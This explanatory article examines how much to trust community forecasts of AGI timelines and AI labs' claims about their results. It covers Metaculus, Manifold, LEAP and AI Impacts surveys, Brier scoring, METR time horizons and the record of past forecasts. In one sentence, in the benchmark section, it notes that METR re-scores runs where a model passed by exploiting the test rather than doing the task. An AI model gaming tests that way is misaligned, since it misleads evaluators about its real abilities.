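# How far to trust community forecasts of AI timelines and AI labs' claims about their own results

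## What are community forecasts and lab claims, and how can either be tested?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People ask most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, although every forecasting group words the definition differently. Hardly anyone can build such a distribution on their own, so people rely on what others say. Some of this information comes from community forecasts, which combine many people's estimates into one. Much of the rest comes from labs, the companies that develop the leading AI models, when they announce what their own models have done.

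The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports community forecasts from a standing panel that the institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

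The second example comes from mathematics. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers the schoolbook way takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the power to about 2.81 in 1969, and later work reduced it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible power to be 2. On 24 November 2026, the lab OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

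When the 9/4 theorem appeared, it was a self-reported result, vouched for by the lab whose model had produced it. Outside mathematicians had already re-proved half of it, the half showing that 9/4 is attainable, after OpenAI published that part in October. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) had also set out the method for other specialists. The full result came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 30 November, Maier knew of no outside run of that check. By 5 December, eleven days after the theorem appeared, there was one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a rebuild of the Lean proof from its source files, which two separate checking programs then accepted. The theorem is proved, and believing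 it no longer requires trusting OpenAI.

People can test a forecast about 2050 indirectly, by checking how the same forecasters, or the same method of pooling forecasts, did on questions whose answers are now known. Nobody can yet run an outside check, meaning a test that the claimant does not control, on the forecast itself.

### How many opinions become one number

Metaculus is the best-known forecasting platform for AI questions. As Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, anyone can sign up, enter a probability and change it until the question closes. The site's headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a small example from the platform's help page, Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins with 20%, and the median drops to 60%, which is Bailey's number. Then Bailey withdraws, and it falls to 50%. A median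 is useful because one extreme forecast cannot move it far. Had Cedar said 1%, the median of the three would still have been 60%. The site hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that early guesses do not anchor later ones.

For years the site also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records. It then "extremised" the result, pushing it away from 50%, on the theory that crowds are underconfident. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, but it appears in older studies of accuracy.

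In a prediction market, people trade shares instead of stating probabilities. A share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so someone who thinks the chance is 40% will buy at 0.30, which pushes the price up. The price then serves as the group's probability. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is one such market and copies its question and rules from Metaculus. It displays an expected year, which is an average, while Metaculus shows a median. Since AGI could come very late but cannot come earlier than now, a few late dates can pull the average well past the median even when the two crowds hold the same beliefs.

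A survey asks a group once and reports the median or average answer. If a second survey gives an earlier date, the respondents may have changed their minds, or different people may have replied. A standing panel avoids this problem by asking the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute panel includes both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale with a maximum of 10. The average among the experts in this group rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a small shift that a change in who answered cannot explain.

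A forecast by a small team with a model is a different kind of object. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The team had added newly tested models to its data. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can handle to double, from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. (The team revised these dates again in November 2026.)

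The advantage is that critics can see which assumption to attack. But according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, one parameter in this team's model can by itself move the date between 2028 and 2050. That parameter governs whether successive doublings get easier or harder. Pooling would average many people's guesses about it, but would also hide the individual guesses.

### What exactly is the forecast about?

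Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether and when an event counts as having happened. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. Its question on "general AI" requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. According to The Decoder, the system must also have the robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions or a demonstration. The institute's panel uses a definition that excludes physical work but requires top-decile performance in every desk occupation. A system could meet either definition and fail the other, so the panel's forecast of 2050 and the Metaculus median of late 2030, as shown in the second half of 2026, refer to different events.

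The panel's criterion is also odd because it depends on whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which means they are partly forecasting their own future opinions.

Resolution criteria can also fail to produce an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Forecasters get no score in either case, and both are more likely for questions about the more distant future.

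A headline year can mislead even when the definition is settled. The panel's 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. That makes the overall chance by 2050 roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% only some years later. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers, but it shows how "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates what they said. A single year also leaves out the spread. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

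### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about seven in ten come true. The usual score for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

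Lower is better. Here is a forecaster with three questions:

| Question | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain on Saturday? | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Will the home team win? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Will the train be late? | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives about 0.137. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Most of that total comes from the football match, for which 60% may have been the right forecast. If an event's true probability is p, even a forecaster who gives exactly that probability should expect a score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.24 when p is 0.6. Metaculus notes of its own record that a score near 0.25 can come from bad forecasting or from questions that really were close to toss-ups. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, and a score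 from only three questions is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill.

The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule that lacks it, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average and a dishonest 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest answer averages about 0.139 and the 5% answer about 0.153.

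One common way to score a forecast of a date or quantity is to treat it as a series of yes-or-no questions ("by 2030?", "by 2031?" and so on) and average the Brier scores across them. Metaculus now uses the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the value that occurred.

### What lies behind a benchmark score

Few lab claims come with a proof that a computer can check. More often, the lab reports a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. It depends on both the model and the test setup: the exact model version, computing budget, tools, prompts, and number of attempts.

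A lab can report very different scores for the same model depending on how many attempts it allows at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks were a coin flip, GPT-5 would score about 50% with one attempt per task and about 66% with six, counting any success as a pass.

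METR makes many such decisions when it tests a model. Its staff first choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds it the results of its actions. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and re-score those by hand. The process takes at least a week or two.

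What comes out is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on the tasks and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified notation, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does it cover all two-hour jobs. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves operating a computer by sight.

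The measure is also less exact than charts of it suggest. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) changed its task set and testing software in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Equal multiples of the horizon also may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

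These problems make it hard to rank two models released a month apart, but they matter much less for the long-run trend, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019. The larger difficulty now is measuring the longest horizons. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on tasks that could be marked automatically. When they were asked to design a new AI evaluation, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

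### How much should a piece of testimony move a belief?

Bayes' rule gives the general answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose four in five used cars of a certain age have never been in a crash, so the odds that a given car is undamaged are 4 to 1. The seller says it is undamaged. Every seller of an undamaged car says that, but so do half the sellers of crashed ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89%. The buyer's own mechanic, who passes 90% of undamaged cars and 10% of crashed ones, then passes the car. The likelihood ratio for that evidence is 9, so the odds rise to 72 to 1, or nearly 99%.

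The seller's statement was some evidence, but much weaker evidence than the inspection, because sellers of crashed cars would often say the same thing. To judge a lab's announcement, we need to estimate how often the lab would announce such a result if it were wrong. To judge a pooled forecast date, we need to estimate how much more often forecasters would settle on that date if it were about right than if it were badly off. No one can measure that for AGI, so we have to use forecasters' records on questions that have already been resolved instead.

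Multiplying the two ratios was valid only because the mechanic examined the car. A mechanic who only repeated the seller's answer would have added no evidence. Forecasters who have all studied the same METR chart have a similar problem. Averaging a thousand of their forecasts reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it doesn't remove an error in the chart.

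## What do the main forecasting groups expect, and do they agree?

Forecasting groups' central dates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2116. The dates differ partly because the groups disagree about the future and partly because they answer different questions at different times.

Besides Metaculus users, Manifold traders and the Forecasting Research Institute's standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), two other groups publish dates that people often quote. One consists of AI researchers. For the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts polled people who had published at six leading AI venues. The organisers polled more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and released the report in 2026. Todd (2026) gives one of its results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

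The other is the AI Futures Project, the small team that forecast the Automated Coder. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave dates for two milestones more advanced than the Automated Coder. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

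| Group | When asked | Who answered | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Second half of 2026 | About 1,800 users | One system passes a set of tests, including school maths and a video game | Median September 2027; middle half September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Second half of 2026 | About 1,900 users | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, shows robotic skill and more | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
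| Manifold | April 2026 | A small number of traders | Same as the row above | Average 2036 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Specialists in computer science, industry, economics and policy | Most of the panel agrees that AI outdoes top-decile professionals in all desk occupations, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | People with strong forecasting records | Same as the row above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
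| AI researchers, "all tasks" | 2023 | Published authors | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, "all occupations" | 2023 | Published authors | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| AI researchers, mathematics | December 2024 | Over 1,000 published authors | AI solves a famous open problem | Median about 2054 |
| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | A small team | Automated researchers beat the best human team | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
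| Lifland and colleagues, Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2026 | A small team | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

### The Metaculus questions

The two Metaculus dates are three years apart because the questions have different requirements. According to The Decoder, the "weakly general" question requires one system that can solve the maths section of the SAT, an American college-entrance test, from a picture and without explicit training. The same system must also be able to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explain how it works. The "general" question requires the longer Turing test and the robot skills. Neither question had resolved when the site showed these dates. Both require someone to test the system and announce it publicly, so a model could have every required skill for some time before the question resolves.

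*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, criticises the "general" definition as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might be able to do any remote job and still not meet it. But it doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas, so another system might meet it and be useless for most remote jobs. The review also suggests that the site may attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

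A third question on the site may show how much the robotics requirement matters. It asks for the time between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, and the median answer from 357 users was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for merely "general" AI. This is only suggestive, because medians from different sets of people don't add up exactly. One reading is that the crowd expects superintelligent software before it expects a robot that can assemble a model car from a kit, the robotic skill required by the "general" question.

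Manifold's market uses the same "general" criteria as Metaculus, so the definition can't explain why its date is later. Its figure of 2036 dates from April, so it is better compared with the Metaculus median from February 2026, which 80,000 Hours gives as 2033. Manifold shows an average and Metaculus a median, which could account for much of the three-year gap. Manifold's market also has so few traders that one confident person can move the price. *Forecasting AGI* describes another Manifold market that defines AGI much more loosely, as AI that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can. Whoever settles that market will have to use a lot of personal judgement.

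### What LEAP's panelists expect

The institute recruited more than 300 experts for LEAP. When the panel began in June 2025, 119 of them worked on AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute reweights the public's answers to match the US population. New questions go out every month until 2028. Panelists also explain their forecasts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three rounds.

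In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, only three years earlier than the experts' 2050.

Two parts of the definition push these dates back. The system must outdo top-decile professionals, by 2025 standards, in every desk occupation, so failure in one occupation is enough to delay AGI. It must also stay within a cost limit, which would exclude a system that did all of this work superbly at ten times the price of human labour. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary describes the target differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version requires more skill, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation.

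The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on a narrower question. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. In the first three rounds, the superforecasters had usually expected less progress than the experts when the two groups differed.

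Their views on AI's effect on society moved in the same direction. The institute used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average forecast of AI's level in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose by 0.20, which halved the gap between the two groups in nine months. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

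The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level also grew, from 38% to 53%. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Of the rest, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it.

### All tasks or all occupations?

In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could fully automate every occupation. The first group's answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's gave a 50% chance by 2116. Even the dates for a 10% chance were a decade apart, at 2027 and 2037.

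This is backwards. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation. For any given year, a consistent forecaster should therefore have

P(all occupations automatable) ≥ P(all tasks automatable)

The researchers' answers violate this by a wide margin. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may have imagined a world in which AI is better at everything but people still hold certain jobs, such as the priesthood. That might be a sensible prediction about employment, but the question was about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. The review also suggests that people didn't think very carefully about their answers.

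Whatever the reason, a change of wording moved the date by 69 years. That is more than three times the gap of about 20 years between LEAP's experts and the Metaculus crowd, so we can't read that gap as purely a difference of opinion.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the survey's two sets of answers and recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of a median: a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The claim that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 relies only on the set with earlier dates. That set gives a 50% chance by 2047, while the pooled answers give a 20% chance by about the same year.

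*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a separate worry, that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to end up in such surveys, which would tend to make the dates too early. The survey's age would tend to make them too late. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve an unsolved maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed two years ago, but much weaker evidence of what they would say now.

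### When 23% was not a probability

LEAP also had trouble with wording. In its first round, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can, among other things, handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

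On average, the experts predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". When the institute published the results in November 2025, it presented these numbers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics on an online forum made two objections. The first was that the panelists had no "none of these" option. Someone who expected AI to stall would still have to choose "slow", a scenario with a good deal of progress, including household robots that can make coffee. The 28% was therefore not the chance that the things in the slow scenario would happen. The second objection, from one critic, was that the slow scenario already came close to AGI. The institute, however, had heard from people who believed the world had reached that scenario by 2025, so readers of the same description evidently disagreed even about what existing AI could do.

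The second objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may consider victory almost certain. Similarly, a panelist who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will call AI in 2030 "rapid" would answer 23% and give a majority for "rapid" no chance. Another panelist might see a 46% chance that half the panel will choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody will. The expected share is again 23% (0.46 × 50%). If the answers are expected shares, 23% is compatible with any probability from 0 to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid".

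The two numbers are equal only if the panel will be unanimous, either for or against "rapid". The expected share choosing "rapid" is then the same as the chance that everyone chooses it.

A report co-author defended the method, arguing that no instrument can measure which scenario is closest to reality. A later vote by a well-informed panel therefore serves as the measure and lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. The co-author at first agreed only to add the words "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had revised the text further, and it now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

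The correction didn't change any forecast, but it removed a number that readers could have compared with other groups' probabilities of fast progress. The 2026 AGI question also relies on a panel vote, but it asks for the probability that more than half will agree, so its 80%, unlike the removed number, is a probability.

### Disagreement that remains

Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and LEAP's AGI in 2050 could both be right. The first concerns one occupation at a few companies, which might pay fifty times a researcher's salary for a much better researcher. LEAP's AGI has to work in every desk occupation at no more than five times the human cost, and most of the panel has to agree that it does. If skills spread slowly from AI research to law or accounting, the two events could be many years apart.

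This explanation is much weaker for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A system that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would very probably meet LEAP's ability standard, so mainly its price or the panel's reluctance could keep it from counting as AGI. Lifland and colleagues give such a system a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. LEAP's experts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall (0.8 × 0.25).

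The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and LEAP's does not. This difference explains only part of the gap between them. If a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would rule out such a system before 2028, the AI Futures Project's range would fall by half, to 17.5–32.5%. That is still about as much probability by the end of 2027 as LEAP's experts assign by 2039.

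Timing explains some of the remaining difference. The panel answered in spring, while the team wrote in November, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. LEAP's panelists may also change their forecasts when the institute asks them again.

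People who answer the same question at the same time disagree too. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. The leaders of AI labs predicted even faster progress. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and the great majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of that.

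Forecasters with strong records also disagree. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who used the Metaculus definition of general AI. In 2022, a group of 33 gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. A year later, the Samotsvety team, which had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from Samotsvety's greater knowledge. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and people who choose to study AI closely may already have been more impressed by AI.

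Profession also doesn't explain much of the disagreement within LEAP. The institute compared its four kinds of experts in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%.

Researchers did disagree in interviews about a narrower topic, the automation of AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading labs that such automation would lead to explosive growth, but 20 of the 25 named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Because the sample is small, the interviews are better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of how many take each side.

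Disagreement over that argument is probably the main reason some forecasts are early and others late. If automated researchers make AI progress much faster, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that can do every desk job could be short. If experiments, computing power or slow feedback hold them back, it could be long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they were asked to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. So they doubted that AI would get that good soon, and also that progress would speed up this much if it did.

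### Where there is a consensus

Forecasters and experts do not agree on a date for AGI that an outsider could defer to. "Experts expect AGI around 2050" and "forecasters expect AGI by 2030" are both defensible reports of a median, but each depends on which group was asked and how AGI was defined. Even "this century" is not fully agreed, since researchers asked in 2023 about automating all occupations put the 50% point at 2116.

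The groups agree much more about less dramatic claims. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the forecasts of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The medians were also similar on the economy, with US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts, and only a small fall in the share of people in the labour force.

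LEAP's experts gave a 70% chance, on average, that AI would be at least a "technology of the century" by 2040, and its superforecasters gave about 66%. A newcomer can reasonably start from this shared expectation that AI will have an effect on the scale of electricity. The expectation is compatible with AGI arriving in 2028 or in 2050, because a technology can have an effect that large without matching human thinking.

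## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Many short-range questions about AI now have answers, and pooled forecasts have usually been more accurate than guessing on them. But since about 2021, most groups of forecasters have erred in the same direction, expecting AI models to improve more slowly than they did.

### The record up to 2023

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an early check of their dates, judged them "just right" overall. But the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.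 Different people may have replied, but a 13-year shift in one year suggests that the new language models had surprised researchers.

Benchmark scores surprised forecasters too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind. Its users predicted the best AI scores each June on MATH, a set of contest problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, and the best model got 50.3%. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that Hypermind's users missed badly again the next year, this time on MMLU. They did better than the Metaculus crowd on MATH, but Steinhardt judged Metaculus more accurate overall, and about as good as his own forecasts. The comparison covers only two questions, but it shows how much accuracy can depend on the choice of crowd.

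In March 2023, a critic argued that Metaculus forecasts about AI were "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237 for some of the site's questions. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Metaculus replied by scoring every resolved AI question on its site. Of these, 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked about a date or quantity. Metaculus scored each date or quantity question as a series of yes-or-no questions.

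| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions | 88 questions about a date or quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (since retired) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (always 50%, or equal probability across the whole range) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Community Prediction's error was 17% lower than that of a forecast made with no knowledge on yes-or-no questions, and 44% lower on date and quantity questions. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the simple median on yes-or-no questions but worse on date and quantity questions. A Metaculus researcher said this was because the crowd had been overconfident on its worst date and quantity questions, and extremising increased that overconfidence.

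Metaculus also argued that 0.207 was a better score than it looked. Someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse on close questions. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

The reply refutes the claim that the forecasts were "near chance", but it doesn't show that they were very informative. Forecasts that are always 40% or 60% can be perfectly calibrated and still give people little information. Always guessing 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. If 29% of the yes-or-no questions had resolved yes, someone who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.206 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Many of the questions concerned laws, funding or company strategy, so the result doesn't purely measure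 how well people foresee AI's abilities. Metaculus was also evaluating its own forecasts, as a reader pointed out when asking for the data. Metaculus directed the reader to its public data interface and offered to share the code.

Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, checked whether forecasters' errors leaned one way, which the site's review had not measured. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall lean, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but by too little to rule out chance.

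When forecasters overestimated progress, they often did so by a wide margin. The true value fell below the 10th percentile of their probability distributions more often than it fell between the 10th and 50th. If the distributions had been accurate, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

About 70% of the forecasts scored better than one that spread probability equally across the range, but the average score was well below the site's average for questions of this kind, despite prize money. Prieto suggested that the questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because even the least popular questions had about 25.

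Prieto also doubted some of the measures. The list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly contains machines that run numerical simulations, so a forecaster could be wrong about that list but right about computing for AI. Paper counts over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after. An analysis of 64 Metaculus AI questions in July 2021 found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, so the tendency to underestimate AI progress is fairly recent.

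### The olympiad gold medal

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity. Most of the tournament's 172 questions are still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 that had resolved by 2025, which covered AI, weapons and climate technology.

The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, for example, solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. In 2022 the superforecasters had given a gold-medal performance a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. On that question alone, their Brier scores would be about 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Participants also gave low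 probabilities to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so the olympiad result alone is weak evidence. If all four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so the evidence in the experts' favour could be as weak as the ratio for the olympiad alone, which is just under 4.

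The timing was unlucky, because participants typically entered their first forecasts around July 2022 and their final ones around October, shortly before ChatGPT came out. But the superforecasters also understood the subject less well than the experts. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. That summer, a model called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%.

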